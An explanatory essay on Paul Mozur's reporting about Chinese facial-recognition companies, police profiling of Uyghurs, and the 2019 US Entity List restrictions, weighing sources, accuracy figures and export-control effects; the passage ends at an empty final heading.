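# Paul Mozur's reporting on China's AI surveillance companies and the US blacklisting of 2019

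## Paul Mozur's reporting on the companies and their police market

In 2018 and 2019, Paul Mozur, a technology correspondent for The New York Times, reported on the sale of facial recognition software, which matches a face in an image to a known person, to China's police. He also reported on how the police used such products against the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of China's Xinjiang region. The six main companies are the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the software start-ups SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put all but CloudWalk on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive goods covered by US export rules without a licence.

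The New York Times made Mozur its global technology correspondent in January 2023, after he had covered the business and politics of technology in Asia for eight years, according to a staff memo that Roush reprinted in *Mozur named global tech correspondent at NY Times* (2023). China expelled him and several other journalists in 2020, and he moved to Taiwan. Three articles he wrote or co-wrote in 2019 were in the staff entry that made the paper a finalist for the 2020 Pulitzer Prize in international reporting. He wrote the first alone, about software that singles out Uyghurs. The second, by Buckley and Mozur (2019), describes the police platform in the Xinjiang city of Kashgar. The third, written with Sui-Lee Wee, covers research into reconstructing faces from DNA.

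Mozur's earlier article, *Inside China's Dystopian Dreams* (2018), is about the market itself. It draws largely on visits and interviews inside China, which later became much harder to do. According to Bouchard's *New York Times Reporters Discuss Covering China's Expanding Surveillance State*, Mozur and his colleague Muyi Xiao have since told the Overseas Press Club that reporters on China must rely on data they can reach from abroad.

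### The six companies

Hikvision and Dahua, both of Hangzhou, make cameras and the equipment that stores and analyses the footage. Hikvision was the largest such company in the world, with 22.6 per cent of the global video surveillance market in 2017, as estimated by the research firm IHS Markit. Its controlling owner is the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (C.E.T.C.), a state-owned manufacturer of military electronics. Hikvision's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists two C.E.T.C. bodies as shareholders, with 39.60 and 1.96 per cent, which together make the "about 42 percent" that Buckley and Mozur give. In the same report, Hikvision says it operates independently of its controlling shareholder. Its chairman, Chen Zongnian, was also chairman of the C.E.T.C. subsidiary that held the larger stake.

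Dahua, about half Hikvision's size, had no such parent. The largest holder of its freely tradable shares was an individual, Fu Liquan, according to Dahua Technology's *2019 Q3 Report* (2019).

The four start-ups, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk, began with software. Megvii, the oldest, was founded in 2011, according to KrASIA's *China's largest facial recognition developer Megvii files for HK IPO*. Private founders set up Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, while CloudWalk came out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, as KrASIA's *Cloudwalk to be the first of China's 4 'AI dragons'* explains. CloudWalk's founder, Zhou Xi, had been a computer vision scientist at the academy, and investors with government ties paid for much of the company's growth, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese State-Backed AI Unicorn CloudWalk Files for $573M STAR Market IPO* (2020). All four companies supplied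 Chinese police departments, as Zhao (2019) reports in *Smart Surveillance Startup Applies for Hong Kong IPO*.

SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu were small compared with the camera makers. Dahua Technology (2019) reported revenue of RMB 23.7 billion for 2018, and Hikvision RMB 49.8 billion. SenseTime's revenue that year was RMB 1.85 billion, according to *Financial Information*, a chapter of its 2021 prospectus. Megvii's revenue more than quadrupled in 2018, to RMB 1.43 billion, according to AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese AI player Megvii files for HK IPO*. For Yitu, the available measure is a valuation, which EqualOcean gives as $2.4 billion.

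CloudWalk's co-founder Yao Zhiqiang claimed revenue of more than CNY 1 billion for 2018, about 60 per cent of it from security, according to EqualOcean's *AI Star CloudWalk Raises Money Before Going Public on STAR*. EqualOcean also reports that the prospectus CloudWalk later filed puts the figure at CNY 484 million. The filed figure is safer because a company answers to a regulator for its prospectus, and the gap is a reason for caution about other figures that start-ups gave the press in these years.

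| Company | Founded | Main product | Owners | Size in 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 2001 | Cameras, storage, analysis software | Listed; C.E.T.C. holds about 42% | Revenue RMB 49.8 bn (2018); 34,392 staff |
| Dahua | 2001 | Cameras, storage, analysis software | Listed; private, led by Fu Liquan | Revenue RMB 23.7 bn (2018) |
| SenseTime | 2014 | Image recognition software for cities, businesses, phones and cars | Private start-up | Revenue RMB 1.85 bn (2018), 3.03 bn (2019) |
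| Megvii | 2011 | Face recognition software, sold with sensors | Private start-up | Revenue RMB 1.43 bn (2018) |
| Yitu | 2012 | Face recognition software | Private start-up | Valuation $2.4 bn (early 2019) |
| CloudWalk | 2015 | Face recognition for police and banks | Start-up from a state academy; government-linked investors | Revenue RMB 484 m (2018), 807 m (2019) |

### How a police system finds a face

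A camera films a street, a station hall or a gate. Software in the camera or on a nearby machine finds the faces in each frame and cuts them out, a step called face detection. The network could not carry the full video from every camera, so the central servers receive mainly these small images and short text records. Hikvision describes this arrangement in its annual report and sells equipment for each level.

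Next, a recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It scores how similar the new list is to that of each person on a watch list. When a score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system alerts the police. An officer then compares the camera image with the photograph on file and decides whether to act.

The length of the watch list matters as much as the quality of the software. The national database of criminals at large held about 300,000 faces, according to Mozur's article of April 2019. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, each innocent passer-by would set off 0.3 false matches on average against that database, and 20 against a list of 20 million. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. This helps to explain why a technology executive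 close to the government told Mozur in 2018 that the state had flagged too many people for the facial recognition of the day. The executive put the number at 20 to 30 million, including suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and political activists.

Software can also guess a trait such as sex or ethnicity from a face. This task, called attribute classification, needs no watch list and is the method used to profile Uyghurs.

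### The police market in 2018

China had an estimated 200 million surveillance cameras when Mozur wrote in July 2018, four times as many as the United States, and analysts expected almost 300 million by 2020. IHS Markit predicted that Chinese buyers would take more than three-quarters of all servers built to search video for faces. An expert quoted in Chinese state media expected the police to spend another $30 billion on surveillance technology in the coming years.

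The figure for the whole market, more than $80 billion in 2017, comes from a less neutral source, Shen Xinyang, chief technology officer of Eyecool, a start-up that was selling surveillance systems to airports and stations. Shen also said that artificial intelligence was still "a very insignificant portion of the whole market" and that most equipment in use was "nonintelligent". The companies' accounts support this. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk together took in about RMB 3.8 billion in 2018 from customers of every kind, which is under 1 per cent of $80 billion.

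Investors were paying for the companies' prospects. SenseTime raised $620 million in May 2018 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, Yitu raised $200 million in June, and Megvii had raised $460 million from a group that included a state-backed fund. Mozur's figures for SenseTime closely match those in *History and Corporate Structure*, another chapter of the company's prospectus. SenseTime dates the agreement to 25 May 2018, with an implied valuation of $4.52 billion and eventual proceeds of $644 million. It had agreed a round at a valuation of $3.16 billion the month before, and it agreed another at $6.3 billion in September.

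Much of the optimism came from two government programmes, Skynet and Sharp Eyes, which paid for camera networks and the software to search them. According to Mozur's April 2019 article, the start-ups' valuations soared in 2018 as China's Ministry of Public Security set aside billions of dollars under the two plans. A police department or city government issued a tender, a public notice of the equipment and software it wanted to buy. Systems integrators, contractors that assemble cameras, servers and programs into one installation, competed for the work and bought software from the start-ups. AVCJ describes Megvii preparing bids with integrators. SenseTime also sold its city software mainly through integrators, and the end users were "primarily municipal governments and their departments".

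Sales to cities then drove the companies' growth. SenseTime served 21 cities at the end of 2018 and 47 a year later. Its revenue from them rose from RMB 530 million to RMB 1.27 billion, and that increase made up nearly two-thirds of the company's growth in 2019. Megvii's equivalent business grew by 270 per cent in the first half of 2019, to RMB 694.8 million, and served 112 Chinese cities, the Taipei Times (2019) reported. It brought in 73 per cent of Megvii's revenue, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*.

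These accounts fit the view that Skynet and Sharp Eyes made the start-ups grow, but they don't show how much the programs contributed. SenseTime's revenue figures do not separate police orders from a city's other purchases, and Megvii's city business included traffic management. SenseTime also earned more from business customers than from cities in 2018. Public bodies were slow to pay, and SenseTime warned investors that the public sector "typically features a long payment cycle".

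### Zhengzhou and Xiangyang

The railway police in Zhengzhou, a city in central China, had glasses with built-in facial recognition and posed with them for state media. Mozur found that the glasses worked only if the person in view stood still for several seconds. Officers used them mostly to check travellers for false identity papers.

In the summer of 2017, police in Xiangyang put cameras and a large outdoor screen at a dangerous crossing. The screen showed jaywalkers' faces, names and identity numbers. Officials told Mozur that people still sorted the images and matched them to identities by hand, although the system would have looked automatic to a passer-by. Jaywalkers had often appeared on the screen weeks after they crossed, and the police had only recently cut the delay to five or six days.

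Mozur found the same gap between display and practice elsewhere. Many police files were still on paper or in incompatible spreadsheets, and equipment that one station had could be missing at the next. These observations are the strongest part of the article because they go against the interests of the officials who supplied them. But Mozur does not name the maker of the glasses or of the Xiangyang screen, so neither case ties any of the six companies to a particular police system.

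### Deterrence by reputation

Mozur argues from these defects that "for technology to be effective, it doesn't always have to work." The Chinese authorities advertise and overstate their surveillance. People cannot tell which cameras recognise faces and which only record, so they behave as if they all recognise faces. Martin Chorzempa, a fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared this to the panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and therefore obey all the time.

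Shan Jun, deputy chief of police at the Zhengzhou railway station, offered a story in support. He said that his officers had caught a heroin smuggler, shown him the glasses during questioning and told him that the glasses would reveal everything anyway. The man then confessed to having swallowed 60 small packs of heroin. If the story is true, the glasses worked as a bluff on a man already in custody, but they had not deterred him from smuggling. It is also a single case, told by an officer whose department it makes look good.

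Xiangyang comes closer to a test. Mozur reports that jaywalking at the crossing fell after the screen went up, but he gives no counts and no comparison with a similar crossing that had no screen. Volunteers also stood guard at the crosswalk, and they may have done as much as the cameras to reduce jaywalking. The threat was also real, since the police did identify people and display them, though late. One detail does favour Mozur's view, because people came to see the screen differently while the equipment stayed the same. According to a local spokeswoman, they at first enjoyed seeing themselves on it, until propaganda outlets told them that it was a punishment.

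Managers of a Xiangyang building complex said that bicycle theft stopped entirely after they installed a facial recognition gate. This third case is weaker than the first two because a gate with an ordinary lock also keeps strangers out.

Mozur's own reporting contains some evidence against the idea that a reputation for surveillance can restrain people. He writes that the average Chinese citizen seemed little concerned about surveillance, and that erratic law enforcement made the state feel remote from everyday life. People who feel that way are probably not behaving as though someone were always watching. The idea is still plausible, and the screen in Xiangyang suggests how it might work. Measuring how large the effect is, or how long it would last after people discovered that a system works badly, would require counts of offences at comparable places with and without the equipment.

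In Xinjiang, people's fear of surveillance rested on much more than its reputation. The writer Wang Lixiong told Buckley and Mozur that the sheer number of people and machines was "part of the deterrent effect". The authorities there had hundreds of thousands of police officers, officials and neighbourhood monitors, and armed guards stood at the checkpoints where Uyghurs had to stop and show their faces to a camera.

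## What databases, tenders and insiders showed about the tracking of Uyghurs

On 14 April 2019, in *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans*, Mozur reported that police in many parts of China were using or seeking software to pick Uyghurs out of a crowd. Police at a checkpoint in Xinjiang can read a person's ethnicity from the identity card, but police in an eastern city with few Uyghurs and no such checkpoints would need another way to identify them.

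The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019) lists four kinds of evidence that Mozur used: five people with direct knowledge of the systems, databases that the police used, procurement documents, and the companies' advertising. An anonymous insider may know best how a system works in practice, but readers cannot check the account. Procurement documents show only what police departments wanted, and advertisements show only what companies claimed to offer. The databases are the best evidence because they come from systems in use.

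Mozur reported the practice in the wealthy cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou, across the coastal province of Fujian, and in Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River in central China. It was unclear how many of China's 11 million Uyghurs it affected. He added on Twitter that the authorities also used facial recognition to look for drug users, the mentally ill and petitioners, who take complaints about officials to higher authorities. A face doesn't show that someone is a petitioner, so the police presumably had these people on watch lists.

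### The Sanmenxia database

Over about a month in early 2019, the Sanmenxia system checked 500,000 times whether a resident was Uyghur. Gizmodo's *‘Automated Racism’* gives three of the labels in the system's records: "rec_gender", "rec_sunglasses" and "rec_uygur". The system used the last to mark a supposed Uyghur 2,834 times and kept an image with each entry. Gizmodo also writes that the police identified Uyghurs 500,000 times, but that is the total number of scans, more than 99 per cent of which produced no such mark.

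To build a classifier of this kind, developers collect photographs of faces and label each one as Uyghur or not. The program gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and a training procedure goes through the collection many times, slightly adjusting the program's internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. The developers then test the program on labelled faces that were not in the collection, and someone chooses the score above which a face counts as Uyghur. Because the program relies on whatever differences it finds between the two sets of photographs, it would tend to miss a Uyghur who looks Han and would probably flag many Kazakhs and others with Central Asian features.

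In a paper for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) stresses that developing software to identify Uyghurs is separate from building face recognition. By his account, it takes a hand-picked collection of thousands of Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of labour. A company therefore has this function only if somebody decided to pay for it.

The 2,834 flags are about 0.57 per cent of the scans. How many were correct depends on two unknown rates: the share of Uyghur faces that the software caught (*h*) and the share of other faces that it flagged by mistake (*f*). If *U* of the scans really showed a Uyghur, then

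*hU* + *f*(500,000 − *U*) = 2,834.

The total fits two illustrative values of *f* equally well. If *f* was 0.5 per cent, the software would have raised about 2,500 false flags and only some 330 correct ones. If *f* was 0.1 per cent, it would have raised about 500 false flags and more than 2,300 correct ones.

The total does limit *f* to about 0.57 per cent, because a higher rate would have produced more than 2,834 flags even if no Uyghur had passed a camera all month. The software therefore seldom flagged people who were not Uyghurs, though it may have missed many who were. The total does not show how many people were flagged, since someone flagged three times a day would account for about 90 flags in a month.

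Officers could look at the stored images and discard obvious mistakes, but they too would be judging by appearance. The database shows that the police ran this function on the general population of a city far from Xinjiang. It is not known how many Uyghurs the police found or what they did about them.

Accuracy figures from elsewhere are of little help. Hikvision claimed at least 90 per cent for a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han, China's majority population, according to IPVM, a website that covers the surveillance industry. If that meant wrongly flagging one non-Uyghur in ten, such a camera would have raised about 50,000 false flags in Sanmenxia. Buckley and Mozur's article of 22 May 2019, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, gives a far lower figure. It cites a study, published in a journal linked to the Ministry of Public Security, that found even the best systems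 can be accurate in less than 20 per cent of cases. But that figure is for facial recognition on security cameras, which dust and bad light can impair, and it does not apply to software that only guesses ethnicity.

### The tenders

Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018, Mozur found. Police in Shaanxi province wanted a camera system that "should support facial recognition to identify Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". Police in Yongzhou asked for software that could "characterize and search whether or not someone is a Uighur". Both requests explicitly sought to identify Uyghurs as a group, which goes beyond ordinary face matching. The departments were a small share of the thousands in China, but they were spread over about half of its provinces.

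IPVM looked at police purchases separately. Hawkins (2020), in *Banned, But Not Broken*, credits it with finding at least eight police projects aimed specifically at detecting Uyghurs. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reports that a dozen police departments were already deploying the technology. Mozur may have counted some of the same departments, so his figures and IPVM's cannot be added together.

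The Ministry of Public Security did not answer the Times's faxed request for comment, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019). In December 2020 China's Foreign Ministry said in response to IPVM's findings that the country's use of facial recognition was "not targeting any particular ethnic groups", a claim the tenders contradict.

### Whether it was the first known case

Mozur called the practice the first known example of a government intentionally using artificial intelligence for racial profiling. Hong Kong Free Press attributes that judgement to the experts he cited. Two earlier reports describe something similar.

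Gizmodo cites a report from early 2018 about software that police in Xinjiang had used to track Muslims since 2017. It alerted them when a target went more than 300 metres from home or work. A government was certainly singling out an ethnic group there, but such an alert needs a list of known people and their addresses, not software that guesses ethnicity from faces. In May 2018, IPVM reported that Hikvision had shown software at a conference in China that labelled people as "ethnic minority", but IPVM had not found a police force using it.

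Mozur's claim holds if it means the first documented government use of software that sorts faces by ethnicity, but it is doubtful for ethnic profiling with artificial intelligence in general, because of what was already known about Xinjiang.

### Who made profiling software

The April article named five of the six companies: Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. Later discoveries independently support the charge most firmly against Hikvision, then against Dahua, which was not among the five, and then against Megvii.

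In November 2019 IPVM found a page on Hikvision's own website for a camera that analysed a person's sex, skin colour and "ethnicity (such as Uyghurs, Han)". China recognises 56 ethnic groups, but the camera sorted people into just these two. Google had first indexed the page in April 2019, the month of Mozur's article. The page is hard to reconcile with the Times's report that Hikvision began phasing out such functions in 2018. Hikvision deleted it soon after IPVM asked about it, and declined to comment. Four years later, the company was still selling cameras of this type, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023).

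In November 2020 an engineer, Serge Bazanski, found code that Dahua had posted publicly on GitHub, with a setting for Uyghurs among the attributes its software could filter. Dahua removed the code and told the South China Morning Post that it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". IPVM then gave the Los Angeles Times screenshots of Dahua's product documents. According to the newspaper's *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021), the support documents for a police platform mention a "real-time warning for Uighurs", and a guide to another police tool lists "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the people it can track.

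Dahua did not respond to the newspaper's questions about the screenshots. Its earlier denial is hard to reconcile with support documents for a police product. The newspaper could not establish whether any police force had switched the features on, so the evidence is much stronger on what Dahua built than on how customers used it.

The main document on Megvii is a test report dated 8 January 2018, which IPVM found on the website of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei had run Megvii's facial recognition software on its own servers and cameras to see whether they worked together. The report lists a "Uyghur alert" among the basic functions and records that Megvii's software passed. Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii said that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but it would not discuss the document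 on the record. A test is weaker evidence than a product on sale, but Megvii's statement does not explain why its software had a function with that name.

The charge against SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk rests on Mozur's own evidence. SenseTime told Hawkins that its technology "has never been applied for any unethical practices".

### The police platform in Kashgar

In their May article, Buckley and Mozur describe a different kind of system, which the police used to gather records about residents they could already identify. C.E.T.C., Hikvision's state-owned parent, developed and sold it. A Times reporter saw it demonstrated at an industry fair in the eastern city of Wuzhen in late 2017. A technician picked out a woman whom police had stopped at a highway checkpoint and called up her photograph, address and identity number. The records also covered her education, her family ties, a link to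 an earlier case, and her recent visits to a hotel and an internet café.

The platform drew on databases with 68 billion records for a city of 720,000 people. That is about 94,000 records per resident, so most are probably single events, such as passing a checkpoint or buying petrol. Buckley and Mozur compare the total with the 19 million records in an American background-check system, which exaggerates the difference if the American records are files on people or cases. The 68 billion figure also comes from a demonstration by the seller. In practice the databases were not fully integrated, and a technician who had worked for the Xinjiang authorities said their surveillance centres needed hundreds of people to watch the cameras.

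Police in Xinjiang enter information through a phone app that is part of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, C.E.T.C.'s system for flagging people there. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it, according to its report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Behaviour the app treats as suspicious includes avoiding the front door, not socialising with neighbours and using any of 51 network tools, such as WhatsApp. When the platform flags someone, it sends an officer to investigate. The researchers had no password and never saw the police's data, so they learned what the system had officers look for, but not how often.

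Leaked government bulletins show what happened to some of the people flagged in Xinjiang. *China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang* (Millward and Peterson, 2020) reports that the platform flagged 24,421 people in four areas of the region in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to internment camps and arrested another 706. No comparable evidence exists of what happened to people flagged in Sanmenxia.

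As Human Rights Watch points out, most of the behaviour on the app's list is unrelated to ethnicity or religion, and the platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. The discrimination is easier to see at the checkpoints. At many, guards waved Han Chinese through "green channels" while Uyghurs queued. The Chinese government told the Times that the programme had improved security and that the camps were job training centres. C.E.T.C. declined to comment.

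### Contracts and ventures in Xinjiang

Millward and Peterson counted more than 1,400 companies that were supplying Xinjiang's surveillance industry by 2020. Of the six companies in Mozur's reporting, Hikvision and Dahua have by far the best-documented work there.

Hikvision had won contracts worth at least $290 million in Xinjiang for cameras and facial recognition, and its cameras hung at mosques and detention camps, according to Buckley and Mozur. The company denied "any inappropriate actions in Xinjiang". IPVM reported in May 2022 that Hikvision had agreed to build and operate police projects in three mainly Uyghur counties for periods of 11 to 21 years, and The China Project notes that the company's own 2020 annual report confirms this. These agreements undercut its defenders' claim that it is a mere supplier with no control over how customers use its products.

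Dahua won nearly $1 billion across five large government projects, according to IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance*. The work included building police stations and installing "WiFi sniffers", which collect data from nearby phones. Dahua later confirmed in a stock exchange filing that it had signed five projects with local governments in Xinjiang, most or all of them in 2016 and 2017. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, the filing announced Dahua's withdrawal from the projects, and Hikvision had left contracts with five local governments earlier the same month. Neither company gave a reason.

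SenseTime's documented links to surveillance in Xinjiang are through joint ventures. In November 2017 it set up a "smart policing" company called Tangli Technology with Leon, a major supplier of surveillance and data analysis in Xinjiang. According to The China Project, the Financial Times reported in April 2019 that SenseTime had sold its 51 per cent stake in Tangli to Leon.

Later accounts confuse the deal. In August 2021 Fortune (2021) wrote that SenseTime had sold stakes in Leon, and in December Fortune (2021) wrote that it had sold 51 per cent of Leon. Hawkins describes Tangli as the partner in the venture rather than the venture itself. The Financial Times version is the most credible because it was written at the time and includes a statement from Leon, the buyer. Leon said that Tangli would continue with its strategy and that its researchers had mastered the key technologies, so the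 police work could continue after SenseTime's ownership ended.

SenseTime had also held 49 per cent of SenseNets, a venture with the video company NetPosa, and sold the stake in 2018 "out of business considerations". Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, later found that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet for months. It contained the locations and ethnicity of more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, 28 per cent of them Uyghurs. Gevers told the Times that about 10,000 checkpoints in Urumqi, the regional capital, had made more than six million identifications in 24 hours. SenseTime had already sold its stake when he found the database, so the leak is not evidence that SenseTime handled the data.

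SenseTime insists that nobody used its technology in Xinjiang, but its chief executive, Xu Li, told Bloomberg in September 2019 that police had bought the technology through third parties and used it. According to a correction to New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China*, which cites the journalist Kai Strittmatter, it was SenseTime and not Megvii that had openly admitted the use of its software in the region.

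Megvii said in a statement carried by Space War that projects in Xinjiang brought in 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018, about RMB 14 million, and nothing in the first half of 2019. The newsletter ChinAI had earlier reported that Megvii was apparently an official technical support unit for a police video laboratory in Xinjiang.

A more serious accusation against Megvii turned out to be wrong. In its study of the police app, published on 2 May 2019, Human Rights Watch wrote that the app used Megvii's Face++ software to compare faces with identity photographs. Megvii had already denied any relationship with the platform, and on 27 May it reported that its access logs showed no active use of the Face++ account in the app's code. Human Rights Watch checked and found that the Face++ code, which was in the log-in function, did not work. It published a correction in June, which Dai reported in *AI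 unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*. The correction clears Megvii of involvement in the version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined, but it does not concern the "Uyghur alert" in the Huawei test or the revenue that Megvii itself declared.

None of these findings about Xinjiang concerns Yitu or CloudWalk.

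## The October 2019 Entity List rule and what it restricted

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, and the rule took effect two days later. Mozur covered the announcement for The New York Times with trade reporter Ana Swanson. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus under it, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies: Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek (speech recognition software), Meiya Pico (tools for extracting data from phones) and Yixin (data analysis).

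The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the Entity List, added CloudWalk on 5 June 2020 in a separate notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020). The notice added nine organisations on the same terms as in 2019, including SenseTime's former venture SenseNets and SenseNets' parent company, NetPosa. It gives no reason for listing CloudWalk eight months after the companies added in 2019.

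### The legal test and the licence

A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides who goes on the list. Its other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Under the published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted, is acting or poses a significant risk of acting against the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States. This standard is much lower than proof in court, and it covers conduct that has not happened yet. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

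The committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" them. A single sentence links all 28 entities to repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The rule gives no evidence about any particular company, only names and addresses. Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin have addresses in Urumqi, while SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek are listed only at addresses in other parts of China. An office in Urumqi does not prove involvement in abuses, but the case against Yitu is especially hard to check because the rule lists no Xinjiang address for it and there is no independent finding about its work there.

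Outsiders had to reconstruct the case from press reports. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institution, did so in *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, which draws on the Times among others. It repeats the accusation against Megvii over the Face++ software, which Human Rights Watch had corrected four months earlier. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the committee relied on the same mistake.

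Anyone supplying a listed organisation needs a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules that decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence, and for whom. The requirement applies whether the organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. The bureau adopted a presumption of denial for almost all items, meaning it refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. It reviews applications case by case for only a few categories, mostly equipment that detects explosives, radiation, or chemical and biological agents, or that protects people from them. The standing exceptions that let exporters ship some goods without applying do not cover listed organisations. Goods already on their way to port or abroad on 9 October could continue.

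### Four transactions

Before the rule, an American chipmaker could sell many ordinary chips to Chinese companies without a licence. Since then it has needed a licence to sell SenseTime any chip subject to the EAR, even a model that another Beijing company can buy freely, and it should expect a refusal.

A distributor in Singapore or China that buys the same chip and resells it to SenseTime needs the licence, because American goods remain under the EAR after they leave the United States. According to CSIS, an American exporter that ignores warning signs of such a resale risks a fine. But a resale abroad is much harder for US officials to detect than a direct shipment.

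A camera module made in Japan with a few American components is usually outside the rule. A foreign-made product bound for China generally comes under the EAR only if more than 25 per cent of its value is controlled American content, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence for China. A $100 module would need a licence on this ground if it contained $30 of such parts, but not if it contained $20. Other provisions, which the US government has widened since 2019, cover some foreign products made with American technology or equipment.

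The rule restricts exports to the listed companies, so it does not stop Americans from buying SenseTime shares or importing Hikvision cameras. JURIST's *US restricts trade access to 14 Chinese entities for actions in Xinjiang* (2021), which covers a later round of listings, explains that the Entity List restricts the supply of goods and is not a full ban on doing business. A separate Treasury list covers dealing in a company's securities.

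### Motive and timing

The US announced the listing in the same week that American and Chinese negotiators were due to resume trade talks. The US government denied any link, according to DW's *US blacklists 28 Chinese firms over Xinjiang 'rights abuses'* (2019). The Chinese government called the accusations "groundless" and said the listing interfered in China's internal affairs. Megvii defended itself by saying that its revenue from Xinjiang was small and shrinking, and Hikvision denied acting improperly there. Nury Turkel, chairman of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, welcomed the listing as a "long overdue designation", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

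CSIS describes the October rule as the first to treat human rights explicitly as a foreign policy interest that justified a listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited only foreign policy as its ground, whereas it had also cited national security when it listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019.

In CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, William Carter and William Crumpler consider whether concern for Xinjiang was a cover for holding back China's AI industry. They conclude that the listing was "about Xinjiang first and foremost", though it also suited the Trump administration's wider aim of protecting American interests in AI. The make-up of the list favours their view, since 20 of the 28 organisations were police bodies that compete with no American company. A government concerned only with AI would have gained little by listing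 the police of Aksu or Altay. But the list also included Hikvision, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii, which Carter and Crumpler count among China's AI champions.

Officials could have had a sincere case for the listings ready for months and still waited to publish it until it would be most useful in the talks. The public record does not settle whether they did.

### Whether the reporting led to the listing

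Mozur's article on minority identification appeared in April 2019, and in May the Times reported that officials were already weighing action against Hikvision. By October the restrictions had been "a long time coming", in Carter and Crumpler's words, and Hikvision had begun to stockpile parts and look for other suppliers. The reporting may have influenced the government, but this order of events is equally consistent with officials and reporters having worked on the same subject at the same time.

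The differences between the list and the April article give some reason to doubt that the article strongly influenced the list. The committee listed four of the five companies the article named, leaving out CloudWalk. It also listed Dahua, iFlytek, Meiya Pico and Yixin, which the article had not named, so it must have had other sources for at least those four.

The committee's finding also differs from Mozur's, which concerned police far from Xinjiang. The rule concerns only Xinjiang and names no police force elsewhere, so it put no new limit on what the police in Sanmenxia or Hangzhou could buy from American companies. The April article may have added to the pressure on the companies, but its central finding had no visible effect on which police forces the committee chose. Showing more than that would require the committee's files or testimony from officials who sat on it.

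### The police computing centre in Urumqi

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross promised that the rule would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). In November 2020, Mozur and his colleague Don Clark reported that a computing centre in Urumqi, which Chinese security forces used for surveillance, ran partly on Intel and Nvidia chips.

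The centre had used American chips since 2016, three years before the rule, according to Nextgov's *Intel, Nvidia Face Questions from Lawmakers on Sale of Supercomputing Chips* (2020), which summarises the Times's findings. Sugon, which built the centre, was added to the Entity List on 24 June 2019, and the Xinjiang police were added on 9 October. The chipmakers' sales to Sugon predated the restrictions, and the Times found no evidence that the sales had broken any law.

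TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, helps to date the machines. Its page *Xinjiang SC Center* lists two, both built by Sugon with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, one from 2018 and one from 2019. The centre's best position was 135th, in November 2019. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Xinjiang* (2020), a December 2020 letter from two members of Congress to Nvidia, gives the same rank for the Urumqi centre, so the machines are probably the same. The letter calls 135th the current rank, but the centre had fallen to 210th by then. TOP500 shows one machine in June 2019 and two in November, so the second entered the ranking after Sugon was added to the Entity List. The sale may still have come before the listing, because Sugon could have bought the chips months earlier.

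The Times's finding that both chipmakers were still selling to Sugon in late 2020 is more troubling for the rule. Such sales would be legal if the companies had licences or if the goods fell outside the EAR. The letter asked Nvidia how many licences it had applied for and how many it had received. Nvidia declined to comment to Nextgov. Intel told the site it does not tolerate the use of its products to violate human rights, and restricts or ends business with a partner when it learns of a concern.

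A listing stops new shipments but does not recall chips that a customer already owns, so even full compliance would not have shut down the Urumqi machines. It can make equipment harder to maintain, since American companies are typically not allowed to supply software updates to a listed customer. One of the two machines was still in the ranking in November 2023, although its entry does not prove that the police were using it.

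### American technology in Chinese policing after 2019

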